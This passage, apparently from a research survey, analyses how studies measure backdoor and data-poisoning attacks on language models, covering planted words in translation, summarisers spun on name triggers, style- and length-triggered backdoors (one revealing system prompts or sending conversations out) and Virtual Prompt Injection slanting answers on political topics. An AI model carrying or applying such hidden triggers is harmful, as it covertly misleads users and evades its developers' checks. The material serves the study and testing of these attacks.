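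BLEU can even improve on the sentences that the attack targets. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues measured it separately on sentences about immigrants and found that it tended to rise as they added poisoned pairs. They think the pairs gave the model useful training on the subject. Adding the word "illegal" lowers BLEU only slightly when the rest of the sentence gets better. The spun translators' lower BLEU therefore doesn't show that their output was more slanted, since a model's score can rise even when it produces the harmful mistranslation the attacker intended.

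Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, used a looser test, counting every translation that contained the planted word anywhere in the sentence. The attack exploited back-translation, in which developers create extra training pairs by having a machine translate ordinary English text into the source language. With 1,024 poisoned English sentences, the basic attack put "madman" into 91.8% of translations that should mention Van Gogh, and "wholesome" into 55.6% of those about cigarettes. "Flat", aimed at "earth", appeared in only 2.6%, because the model had seen many correct uses of both words. A refined version raised this to 40.1%.

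A word like "flat" can also appear in a correct translation, such as one of a sentence about people who believe the earth is flat. Even a fixed-word attack therefore needs a clean score if the word is common. The "wholesome" cigarette also shows how similar these attacks are to spin in translation, since both add an adjective that is not in the source. The attacker chooses the adjective in the conventional attack, while a spun model generates one that suits the sentence.

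*Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack on one language pair carries over to another. The researchers poisoned only the Malay–Javanese training data of a six-language model and then tested Indonesian–English translation. For each attack, they translated 100 Wikipedia sentences that contained the trigger and counted the outputs that contained the planted word. The average success rate was between 13% and 20%, depending on the method.

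Only one method reached the 20% given in the abstract. That method inserted sentences in the wrong languages into the Malay–Javanese data, and a standard language filter removed about half of them. The method also lowered BLEU for Malay–Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2, but the average over all language pairs stayed at 20.6, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the drop.

Wang and colleagues also collected human ratings, which the spinning papers lack. For each of two language pairs, a native speaker gave 50 translations scores out of ten. Accuracy ratings fell from 7.7 to 7.6 for English–Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 for English–Indonesian. With one rater and 50 translations per pair, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

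### Success as reversed sentiment

The conventional attack closest to spin is in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024). They replaced some reference summaries in a training set with versions that reversed the sentiment, then trained BART, T5 and Pegasus summarisers on the altered set. The attack had no trigger, so it could affect every article.

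Their main measure, the sentiment inversion rate, matches each summary sentence to a source sentence and checks whether the sentiment has flipped. Its classifier has a neutral label, unlike the one used for spinning. An accurate summary of bad news does not count as slanted, because the source sentence is negative too. But the measure would miss slant that comes from choosing which facts to include. For example, it would not flag the spun summary that mentions the earlier lion attack, since the article reports the attack just as negatively.

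The attack needed far more poisoned data than the translation attacks. When Thota and Nilizadeh tested T5 on news articles with poisoned data selected for BART, 23.5% of the summaries were inverted at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 80.4% at a rate of 20%. The training sets had only 2,000 examples, so 20% was 400 summaries. At poisoning rates of about 15% and above, the summaries from their toxic version of the attack had average toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.7 on Google's Perspective service, which scores text from 0 to 1.

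As a side effect, poisoning led the models to take sentences from the source instead of writing their own, which neither sentiment nor toxicity scores would reveal. Thota and Nilizadeh measured this by finding the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence and averaging the similarities. The shift began when 7.5% of the data was poisoned for BART-large, and at 10% for the other two models.

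These findings are in tension, because a sentence copied word for word cannot have the opposite sentiment from its source. The similarity score may partly explain this, since "The plan was a success" and "The plan was not a success" share nearly all their words, and a reversed sentence could therefore look like a copy. Counting exact matches separately would show how much text was really copied.

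*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) also found that poisoned summarisers shift towards copying. Clean models of the same general design as BART already scored about 0.68 to 0.71 on its measure of copying, so a high score is hard to interpret without a clean baseline. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not measure copying in their spun models. Doing so would directly test whether the Newsroom summariser resisted spin because it was mostly repeating the article.

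## How the choice of trigger changes the result

Most of the summarisation results above come from models trained on one trigger, the word "Bolshevik". When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the XSum summariser positive spin with fifteen other triggers, the gain over the clean model ranged from 8.4 to 29.5 points.

### Why spin uses ordinary names

The attacker does not control the input to a spun model, so the trigger must be something journalists would write anyway. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used only proper nouns for summarisation, because names are the natural target of spin. They suspect that frequent common nouns would be harder to use, since a model can learn less from a word that appears in many contexts.

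Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, distinguish between backdoors that an innocent user activates by accident and those that an attacker activates on purpose. Accidental activation calls for short, common words. The attack in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) needs a less common trigger, because one that came up in everyday chats would activate the backdoor at the wrong time. It uses "dormant", which is rare in ordinary chats but fits several subjects, such as volcanoes and bank accounts.

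| Type of trigger | Example | Who can activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "cf" at the start of a request | Almost only the attacker |
| Name | "Twitter" in a news article | Anyone who writes about the company |
| Topic | Any text about politics | Anyone who writes about the subject |
| Writing style | A request in biblical language | The attacker, or anyone who happens to write that way |
| Input length | 90 tokens or more | Anyone whose input is long enough |

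The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls a trigger explicit if it consists of particular characters or sentences, and implicit if it is a style or sentence structure.

### Writing style

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six styles as triggers: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal, and a step-by-step style the paper calls Structure. A language model rewrote ordinary requests in the chosen style. Apart from its unusual trigger, the backdoor was conventional. The backdoored model was meant to answer the rewritten requests normally but add a fixed sentence directing readers to a website.

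How well a style works depends heavily on the model and the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, Structure had a success rate of 86.5% in Mistral but only 1.5% in LLaMA-3.1, a model of similar size. Wei and colleagues then added loss terms that reward the fixed sentence after triggered requests and penalise it after others, which raised the rate in LLaMA-3.1 to 94.0%. The rare token "cf" had reached 98.5% in LLaMA-3.1 without the added terms.

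Ordinary text can also resemble a trigger style, which makes false triggers more likely. On customer-support tickets, the legal style had a success rate of 90.0% in LLaMA-3.1, but its false trigger rate was 73.5%. Formal language in the tickets may be part of the reason, but such errors can have other causes. A LLaMA-3.1 backdoor triggered by the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" misfired on 36.5% of the tickets, which are unlikely to discuss 3D films.

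### Input length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. The "meta" in its title refers to information about the input, such as its length and the positions of its tokens, whereas in the "meta-backdoors" of 2021 it referred to the meta-task that the output must satisfy. The simplest version of the attack makes a classifier give a fixed label.

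Wen and colleagues trained models to react when the input's length was above a threshold, within a range, or equal to an exact value. In Gemma-3-4B, a threshold trigger succeeded on 99.5% of long inputs. Lengths close to the target also partly activate such backdoors. One model learned to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) when the input had at least 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, and reached 100% only at 67.

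Conversation length, like a name, can activate a backdoor without any action by the attacker. In another experiment, the model was supposed to send a conversation to an outside address once it grew long. The model produced a correct command to do this in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700, although only 32 conversations were that long.

Wen and colleagues also tested what the threshold model had learned to react to. They kept the text of short inputs the same but changed the numbers that mark each token's position. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate of the attacker's label from 24.2%, about its normal frequency, to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between positions, which normally grow with the number of tokens.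 A model trained on an inserted name could also learn to react to something slightly different from the name, such as a word that doesn't belong in the article.

### Fifteen names and phrases

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sorted the capitalised words and word pairs in XSum by frequency to choose their triggers. They picked three words and three pairs at random from the 500 most frequent of each kind, and three of each from those that occur between 10 and 100 times. The last three triggers came from a list of joke names. The clean model's share of positive summaries is 41.2% in every case.

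| Type | Trigger | Positive, trigger | Gain in points | ROUGE-1, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular word | Twitter | 69.5% | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Popular word | Mercedes | 70.1% | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| Popular word | Michael | 69.7% | 28.5 | 39.5 |
| Popular pair | Crystal Palace | 51.6% | 10.4 | 40.8 |
| Popular pair | Prime Minister | 51.9% | 10.7 | 40.9 |
| Popular pair | United Nations | 50.9% | 9.7 | 40.9 |
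| Rare word | Studebaker | 50.2% | 9.0 | 40.9 |
| Rare word | Minsky | 52.5% | 11.3 | 40.9 |
| Rare word | Mozilla | 70.7% | 29.5 | 39.3 |
| Rare pair | Bale Group | 68.7% | 27.5 | 39.7 |
| Rare pair | Westminster Bank | 52.0% | 10.8 | 40.8 |
| Rare pair | David Attenborough | 49.6% | 8.4 | 41.0 |
| Invented | Mark De Man | 68.0% | 26.8 | 39.7 |
| Invented | Marsha Mellow | 69.1% | 27.9 | 39.4 |
| Invented | Sal Manilla | 62.8% | 21.6 | 40.2 |

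Seven triggers gained between 8.4 and 11.3 points, and the other eight gained between 21.6 and 29.5. Neither a trigger's frequency nor its number of words explains the split. Three of the six popular triggers and two of the six rare ones are in the higher group, and the rare words "Mozilla" and "Studebaker" are about 20 points apart. Only one of the six real two-word triggers is in the higher group, but all three invented names are too, and they have two or three words each.

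In the spinning experiment, all three popular single words had large gains, even though ordinary training articles already mention popular names. Unless the attacker removes those articles, the loss rewards the opposite slant on them, so popular names might be expected to do worse. Conflicting examples of this kind did weaken some of the length triggers. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the length condition, success fell to 78.1% for an exact length, but only to 94.9% for a threshold.

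Every trigger with a large gain has a lower ROUGE-1 score than every trigger with a small gain, so another possible explanation is that the two groups strike different balances between slant and summary quality. Longer training alone moved the "Twitter" model from one group to the other, leaving it with the same sentiment score as "David Attenborough".

### What one run per trigger can show

All fifteen models became clearly more positive when the trigger was present, which is good evidence that the attack does not depend on one lucky word. The differences between triggers are harder to interpret, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report one result for each. The gain for trigger i in training run j can be written as:

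gainᵢⱼ = μ + tᵢ + rᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average gain, tᵢ is the effect of the trigger, and rᵢⱼ is the effect of chance factors in that run, such as the order of the training examples. With a single run per trigger, nobody can separate tᵢ from rᵢⱼ.

There is some evidence that the type of trigger matters. Three of the five types fall entirely within one group, with popular words and invented names all producing large gains and popular pairs all producing small ones. If the eight large and seven small gains were assigned to the triggers at random, at least three types would have only large or only small gains in 360 of the 6,435 possible arrangements, or 5.6%. This evidence is fairly weak, especially since the two groups became apparent only from the results.

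The December paper also reports two results for "Bolshevik", 65.3% and 65.8% positive, in what seems to be the same setting. If these come from separate training runs, chance may have little effect on this attack, but two runs are too few to rule out an occasional large change.

The style experiments show that a single result can be misleading. The first column of figures below appears to come from single runs, because every value is a multiple of 0.5%, which is what one run on 200 test requests would produce. The second column gives averages over ten runs in what appears to be the same setting.

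| Trigger in LLaMA-3.1 | Single result | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token "cf" | 100.0% | 99.95% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 99.35% |
| Structure | 94.0% | 92.45% |
| Shakespearean | 94.0% | 89.65% |
| Poetic | 73.5% | 73.50% |
| Biblical | 96.0% | 68.35% |
| Legal | 63.0% | 62.65% |
| Informal | 90.5% | 49.30% |

The biblical style falls from first to fourth among the six styles, and the informal style falls from fourth to last. Results for the explicit triggers barely change, so testing with "cf" alone would not have shown how much the results for styles vary.

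### What the clean score measures

The December table lists the same clean scores for all fifteen triggers, but inserting different triggers into the clean model's input should give slightly different scores. The table's clean ROUGE-1 of 41.7 is much closer to July's clean score on unaltered articles than to the score after a word was replaced, so it probably comes from articles without a trigger. This may matter little for sentiment, which the replacement did not change in July. But without a separate clean score for each trigger, readers cannot tell whether "Prime Minister" affects the clean model's summaries differently from "Mozilla".

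The choice of baseline matters more for quality. In the December table, the seven triggers with small gains lower ROUGE-1 by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Compared with July's clean score on altered articles, they lower it by at most 0.25 points, so almost all of their apparent damage could come from replacing a word. The other eight triggers still lower it by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

### Placing the trigger in the text

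The simpler way to add a trigger is to replace a random token in the article with the trigger and leave the reference summary unchanged. For example, "The mayor opened the new bridge" might become "The mayor Mozilla the new bridge".

Training rewards the model for predicting the words of the reference summary, which almost never include the trigger, even though the article always does. The model therefore learns to give the trigger a very low probability in its summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that models trained this way never mentioned the trigger, so a summariser spun in favour of a politician would write positive summaries that leave out the politician's name.

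The other method, "smart replace", substitutes the trigger for every occurrence of a name that appears in both the article and its reference summary. The model can then learn to use the trigger as a name. For the trigger "Bolshevik", the gain was 24.1 points with this method and 19.3 with random placement. Better grammar may explain the difference, but so may the number of triggers, because smart replace can insert several into one article. Inserting the same number with both methods would separate these explanations.

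The fifteen-trigger table probably reflects random placement. Its figures match those in the July paper, where Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced a random token with the trigger. The match includes the ROUGE-L score for "Marsha Mellow", the only one that rises when the trigger is present. The comparable figure for "Bolshevik" is therefore 19.3 points, which falls in the gap between the table's two groups, so the split may be less sharp than it looks from the fifteen triggers alone.

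### Position within the text

Raghuram and colleagues systematically tested the effect of trigger position on FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model. They added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive film reviews in a training set, then measured how often the phrase made the model label negative reviews as positive. A model trained without the poisoned reviews made this error 9.9% of the time.

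| Position in training | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random | Tested after tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| After tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

A test that always puts the trigger in the same position as in training can greatly overstate how well the attack would work on other people's text. The model trained with the trigger at the end scored 99.2% when the trigger was at the end, but only 35.2% when it was at random positions. At random positions, the model trained with the trigger after the tenth word scored 83.0%, while the model trained with random positions scored 63.8%. On IMDb film reviews, which are much longer, these last two scores fell to 32.1% and 16.8% respectively.

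Other studies disagree about how much the trigger's position matters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoors for harmful requests worked largely regardless of position. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) found that position did matter for a backdoor that restores material a model was supposed to have forgotten. The backdoor's effectiveness score fell from 42.1 with three irrelevant tokens before the trigger to 27.6 with seven. That attack relies on the trigger lining up with early tokens that the model pays unusual attention to, so moving the trigger weakens it. Testers therefore need to measure the effect of position for each attack.

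### Designing a better test

A good test needs several triggers of each type, because one favourable trigger can hide a general weakness. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tried nine phrases as triggers for a backdoor that makes a model consult the attacker's server. Phrases typical of test instructions, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", activated it on 94% to 95% of triggered inputs and 0% to 18% of others. With medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", the false trigger rate was 28% to 29%, close to the 32% for a backdoor with no trigger condition. Their later experiments used the phrase that best separated triggered inputs from others, so those results are not typical of all triggers.

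Similar names and parts of names also need testing. In the film-review experiment, using only "seriously" as the trigger reduced success from 99.2% to 20.9% when the trigger was at the end. News articles often give a full name once and then use only the surname, so a backdoor trained on "David Attenborough" might react to only one mention in a long article. By contrast, the 2026 study of backdoors for harmful requests found that words not used as triggers in training could also activate them. The summariser spun on "Twitter" also reacted to "Facebook".

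The most important test uses articles that already mention the name, because the attacker wants to slant the output for those articles. In the 2021 experiments, the name instead replaced a word or another name in an article about something else. XSum's test set holds about 5% of the dataset's articles, so a name that occurs 10 to 100 times in the whole dataset would appear only about 0.5 to 5 times in the test set. Testers would have to collect new articles for names this rare.

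The following sets of articles would cover these cases. Testers would run both the spun model and the clean model on each.

| Test articles | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Articles that already mention the name | Slant on the texts the attacker cares about |
| The same articles with an unrelated name substituted | Whether the slant depends on the name or the subject |
| Other articles with the name near the beginning, middle or end | The effect of position |
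| Other articles with a similar name or only a surname | How closely a word must match the trigger |
| Other articles with an unrelated name inserted | Whether any out-of-place name causes the slant |

Each trigger also needs several training runs. If the gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 4.5 points (10/√5). That would be precise enough to check whether the 17-point difference between the average gains of the two groups is real. In July 2021, one run took 22 hours on one graphics card, so five runs for each of fifteen triggers would have taken 1,650 hours on one card, or about two weeks on the five cards that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for the December paper.

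## Measuring slant in instruction-following models

Each model in the earlier experiments was spun for a single task. An instruction-following model performs the task the user describes, so the same model may summarise an article, write a poem and explain a politician's health policy. Developers usually make such a model by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and good responses.

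This change makes the older measurements hard to use. A request such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" has no single reference answer, so there is nothing to compare the output with using ROUGE or BLEU. People can also ask about Biden in many ways, so the trigger is often a topic rather than a word. Researchers now mostly use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's output, instead of the sentiment classifier and the word-overlap score.

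### Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2023 with *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. In their attack, the model behaves as if the user had typed an extra instruction. Let x be the user's request, T the set of requests about the chosen topic, and p the extra instruction, called the virtual prompt. The attacker wants:

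output = response to (x + p) if x is in T

output = response to x otherwise

To make the poisoned examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write requests about a topic. They attached the virtual prompt, which asked for a subtly more negative (or positive) tone towards the topic where appropriate, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answer the requests. They then deleted the virtual prompt, leaving ordinary requests paired with slanted answers.

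Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and 52,000 training examples, by replacing 520 of the examples (1%) with poisoned ones. They tested each attack on 200 new requests about its topic. ChatGPT rated each response's sentiment towards that topic from −5 to +5, and the table gives the share of negative responses, meaning those that scored below zero. "Told openly" means that the testers typed the extra instruction into the request.

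| Model | Told openly? | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca | Yes | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca with unslanted examples on the topic | No | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Alpaca with the virtual prompt applied to random requests | No | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca with Virtual Prompt Injection | No | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | No | 0.5% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
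| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

With 200 requests, the standard error of each share is at most 3.5 points, so the choice of requests cannot explain the large gains.

The control trained on unslanted examples shows that extra training on a topic does not by itself make the answers negative. The control with random requests is weaker than it looks, because many of its training answers probably contain no slant. Its virtual prompt specifies a negative tone towards Biden "when appropriate", and most random requests have nothing to do with Biden.

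Yan and colleagues treat the last row as an upper bound, because text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers and in that row receives the extra instruction directly. The attacked Alpaca came within five points of this bound on every topic and slightly exceeded it on Biden. The bound applies only to this virtual prompt, and an attacker who asked for open hostility instead of a subtle change might well get a higher share.

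The test requests also limit how high the score can go. Some ask for a plain fact, such as the president Biden served under, and others ask for Biden's achievements. No sensible answer to these would be negative, so a score of 100% is unrealistic. This may be why the effect stopped growing at a poisoning rate of about 1%. Only 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%.

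Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because the pretraining data already contained so much text about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. Another of their experiments fits this idea. When they kept the amount of poison at 0.5% and added unslanted examples about Biden equal to 1% of the training data, the negative share fell from 44.5% to 13.0%.

### Contrast instructions

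The 200 requests about the topic are one of three test sets. A general set of 218 requests covers 29 skills and tests whether the model still works. A contrast set contains the same kinds of question about related subjects and tests how far the slant spreads. The contrast set is the harder kind of false-trigger test, in which the subjects resemble the trigger.

For each attack, Yan and colleagues chose nine contrast topics and had ChatGPT write 200 requests about each. They also compared embeddings to measure how similar each topic was to the target. The table shows the change in the share of negative responses.

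| Attacked topic | Change on the topic | Most similar contrast topic | Change there | Average change over nine contrast topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | +44.5 points | Kamala Harris | +1.5 points | +0.3 points |
| OpenAI | +66.0 points | DeepMind | +5.3 points | +1.4 points |
| Abortion | +22.0 points | Euthanasia | +2.9 points | +0.4 points |

The attacks were therefore well targeted. Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance, but in all three attacks the contrast topic most similar to the target had the largest increase of the nine. If similarity made no difference, this would happen about once in 729 times (9 × 9 × 9), so a little of the slant probably spreads to very similar topics.

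A contrast topic also needs its own score from the clean model. The attacked model gave negative answers to 36.0% of the requests about Donald Trump, and the clean model did so for 35.5%. Without the clean score, the 36.0% would look like a serious side effect of the attack. The published contrast results cover only negative steering and count only negative responses, so they would not show that a model had become more flattering about Biden's rivals unless the flattery replaced criticism.

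### When the quality score detects slant

GPT-4 rated the quality of each response from 1 to 10. On the general requests, the attacked models' averages were within 0.1 points of the clean model's 5.1. On the attacked topics, the average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion.

ROUGE can miss slant completely, while GPT-4, when used to score quality, may mark an answer down for being biased. GPT-4's score for text-davinci-003 on Biden fell by 2.1 points when the model was openly told to be negative. The attacked Alpaca lost about the same, although nobody had tampered with text-davinci-003. Yan and colleagues conclude that the biased content itself caused the loss. A tester therefore could not tell from the drop whether the attack had damaged the model's writing or only its fairness.

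The drop also raises doubts about how subtle the slant was. If only the responses that turned negative lost quality, they lost an average of 4.5 points on Biden (2.0/0.445), 3.9 on OpenAI and 4.5 on abortion. The examples in the paper lost far less. One negative answer about Biden's policy on gun violence mentions critics who think he has not done enough. GPT-4 gave it 7, compared with 8 for the clean model's answer. A negative answer about OpenAI's training data scored 8, one point more than the clean answer. Either many of the other negative answers were much cruder than these, or the attack also harmed answers that did not turn negative.

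### Positive steering

Yan and colleagues also trained models to speak well of the same topics. The gains were smaller for Biden and OpenAI, and they attribute this to the clean model's already high share of positive answers. The next table shows each gain divided by the share of responses that did not already have the target label, as in the comparison of the summarisation attacks.

| Topic | Target | Clean | Attacked | Gain in points | Gain as share of room |
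|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5 | 45% |
| Joe Biden | Positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 10.5 | 60% |
| OpenAI | Negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 66.0 | 70% |
| OpenAI | Positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 | 83% |
| Abortion | Negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0 | 24% |
| Abortion | Positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 37.5 | 58% |

After this adjustment, positive steering did better than negative steering on all three topics. It also had the larger gain in points on abortion, the only topic on which most of the clean model's answers were not already positive.

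The labels may also hide some positive slant, because an answer that goes from mildly approving to gushing is still labelled "positive". Under positive steering, the quality of answers about Biden fell by 0.7 points although only about one more answer in ten was positive, so some of the answers that kept their label may have changed too.

### Token and topic triggers compared

Das and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by the model's builder, using the same three topics and test requests. They ran over 1,000 evaluations of Llama-2 chat models, mostly the 7-billion-parameter version, at poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

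Two of the five attacks use particular words as triggers. The Composite Backdoor Attack needs several trigger words in different parts of the request, while EmbedX links ordinary words to a trigger that it optimises inside the model's embeddings. The other three respond to the topic. Virtual Prompt Injection uses slanted answers written by GPT-4, and plain fine-tuning uses slanted answers that Llama-2 itself wrote. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a slanted answer to its original one.

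GPT-5-nano scored the negativity of each response from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the score by 10. The clean model's average was 0.13. The table shows the scores for negative attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three topics.

| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Words | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
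| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative slant, and that most attacks get stronger as the poisoning rate rises. The table only partly supports both claims. Plain fine-tuning, which uses the topic as its trigger, had no effect until all the training data was poisoned. Only the Composite Backdoor Attack grew steadily stronger as the rate rose. Virtual Prompt Injection was no stronger at 100% than at 5%, which agrees with the original study, where its effect levelled off at about 1%.

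In another variant, each poisoned training answer contains a normal answer followed by the slanted one. This raised the average for Virtual Prompt Injection from 0.37 to 0.48, mainly because of an increase on the topic of abortion, but it slightly weakened the Composite Backdoor Attack.

The results at 100% are hard to interpret as backdoors. The training data has no ordinary examples to teach the model to keep the slant to one topic or one trigger word, so the model may have become more negative about everything. Contrast instructions would show whether it had, but the study measured only negativity on the attacked topic, general ability, and how both changed after attempts to remove the backdoor.

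General ability was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The clean model answered 46% of the questions correctly. Virtual Prompt Injection left that figure unchanged, and most of the other attacks lowered it by less than five percentage points. MMLU is useful because its scores do not depend on a judge, which might mark text down for being slanted. But it does not test writing, so a model could score well on it and still produce terrible answers about Biden.

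The MMLU results show that one apparent success is misleading. Before Das and colleagues tried to remove any of the backdoors, the highest negativity score for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.61, from the DPO model trained to criticise Biden at a 5% poisoning rate. That model scored only 21% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The corresponding models at 33% and 100% poisoning scored 23% and 19%. Like the collapsed summarisers of 2021, these models look successful only if the tester ignores their performance on ordinary tasks. Das and colleagues write in summary that all the attacks preserve ability well, but that is not true of these three models.

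### A share is not an average

Yan and colleagues found that 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative. Das and colleagues gave the same attack a score of 0.45 on Biden at 5% poisoning. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that one confirms the other.

Suppose that 100 answers receive scores from 0 to 10 for negativity, and that any score above 0 counts as negative:

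| Answers | Share negative | Mean score, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 score 10, the rest 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50 score 2, the rest 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| All score 1 | 100% | 0.10 |

A few harshly critical answers can produce the same mean score as many mildly critical ones. With whole-number scores, a mean of 0.45 could come from any share of negative answers between 45% and 100%. The share of negative answers doesn't show how severe they are, because Yan and colleagues' method counts −1 and −5 equally. Both of the negative answers described above scored only −2. Publishing how many answers received each score would solve both problems.

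The judges also measured different things. ChatGPT rated sentiment towards a named topic, whereas GPT-5-nano is prompted to rate how negative the text is, with no topic named. An answer could therefore get a high negativity score from GPT-5-nano if it lists the wars and crises facing Biden's government without criticising Biden, or if it defends him by attacking the opposition. The 2021 sentiment classifier had the same weakness.

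Abortion is especially difficult to score this way because a negative sentence, such as "Bans on abortion endanger women's lives", can support access to abortion. Naming the topic helps, but a tester who wants to know which side an answer favours has to ask the judge that directly.

### Why positive slant barely registered

When Das and colleagues trained for positive slant, a successful attack should have lowered the score from the baseline of 0.13. The lowest score for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.10, and the averages for the five attacks ranged from 0.11 to 0.15. Some DPO models became more negative, scoring as high as 0.22 on Biden.

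They offer two explanations. One is a ceiling effect: the model was already positive and had little room to improve. This is also Yan and colleagues' explanation for their smaller gains. The other is that positive answers are harder to learn. To support it, Das and colleagues measured how well the clean model predicted the slanted training answers. They also calculated a likelihood margin:

margin = log P(negative answer | request) − log P(positive answer | request)

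The margin was positive for all three topics, which means the clean model gave the negative answers a higher probability. The table shows the perplexity of the training answers beside the negativity that Virtual Prompt Injection achieved, averaged over the four poisoning rates.

| Topic | Perplexity of positive answers | Perplexity of negative answers | Negativity after a negative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
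| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 0.23 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 0.49 |

OpenAI was the easiest of the three topics to make negative, in this study and in Yan and colleagues', even though its negative answers have the highest perplexity. Perplexity clearly does not determine by itself how hard a slant is to learn, though three topics are too few to rule out that high perplexity makes it harder.

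The two explanations are also in tension, because positive answers should normally be more predictable for a model that already writes them. Both can be true if the positive training answers were much more effusive than the model's usual style, but then the model still had room to become more positive.

The scoring scale is a simpler explanation. The judge's prompt defines 0 as no negativity and places positive and supportive text there too. Neutral and highly positive answers can therefore both score 0, so an attack that made every neutral answer promotional might not change the average. The baseline of 0.13 shows that the clean model's answers contained little negativity, but not whether they were neutral or favourable.

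Abortion gives the clearest comparison. Yan and colleagues used a scale from −5 to +5 and saw the share of positive answers rise from 35.5% to 73.0%. Das and colleagues used the one-sided scale and saw the score for the same attack move from 0.13 to about 0.12. The models also differed, and Llama-2's chat version may be less likely than Alpaca to take sides on abortion. Rescoring the saved answers on a two-sided scale would show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

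In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) began from a different starting point and also found the opposite asymmetry. They poisoned preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. Developers use such data to train a reward model that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In each of the experiment's three rounds, the language model wrote 32 responses to each request, the reward model picked the best, and the language model was trained on the chosen responses.

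The attack had no trigger and aimed to make the model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Refugees, in a positive or negative way, whatever the request. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. When the target was positive, at least 95% of the model's top-ranked responses mentioned the name positively for ten of the twelve combinations of name and dataset. The rate for negative targets was below 95% for all twelve combinations and 3% or less for five of them.

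Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a response only if it contained the target name, and few ordinary responses mention Coca Cola at all. Both positive and negative slant could therefore increase substantially, but positive slant was easier to produce. The clean reward model's scores do not fully explain this difference. It scored the positive poisoned replies higher on one dataset, but positive attacks also did better on the other, taken from Reddit, where it scored the negative replies slightly higher.

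The 2021 summariser shows the same pattern. Most of its clean summaries counted as negative, and positive spin had the larger gain. Across these results, the direction that looks harder depends on where the clean model starts and on whether the scale can measure the change, so the results do not support a general rule that models resist positive slant.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Das and colleagues report human ratings of their models' answers, so their results depend on how well the judges' scores match people's. *Best-of-Venom* reports a manual review of 480 samples, which found that Google's PaLM 2 had labelled the sentiment correctly 90.2% of the time.

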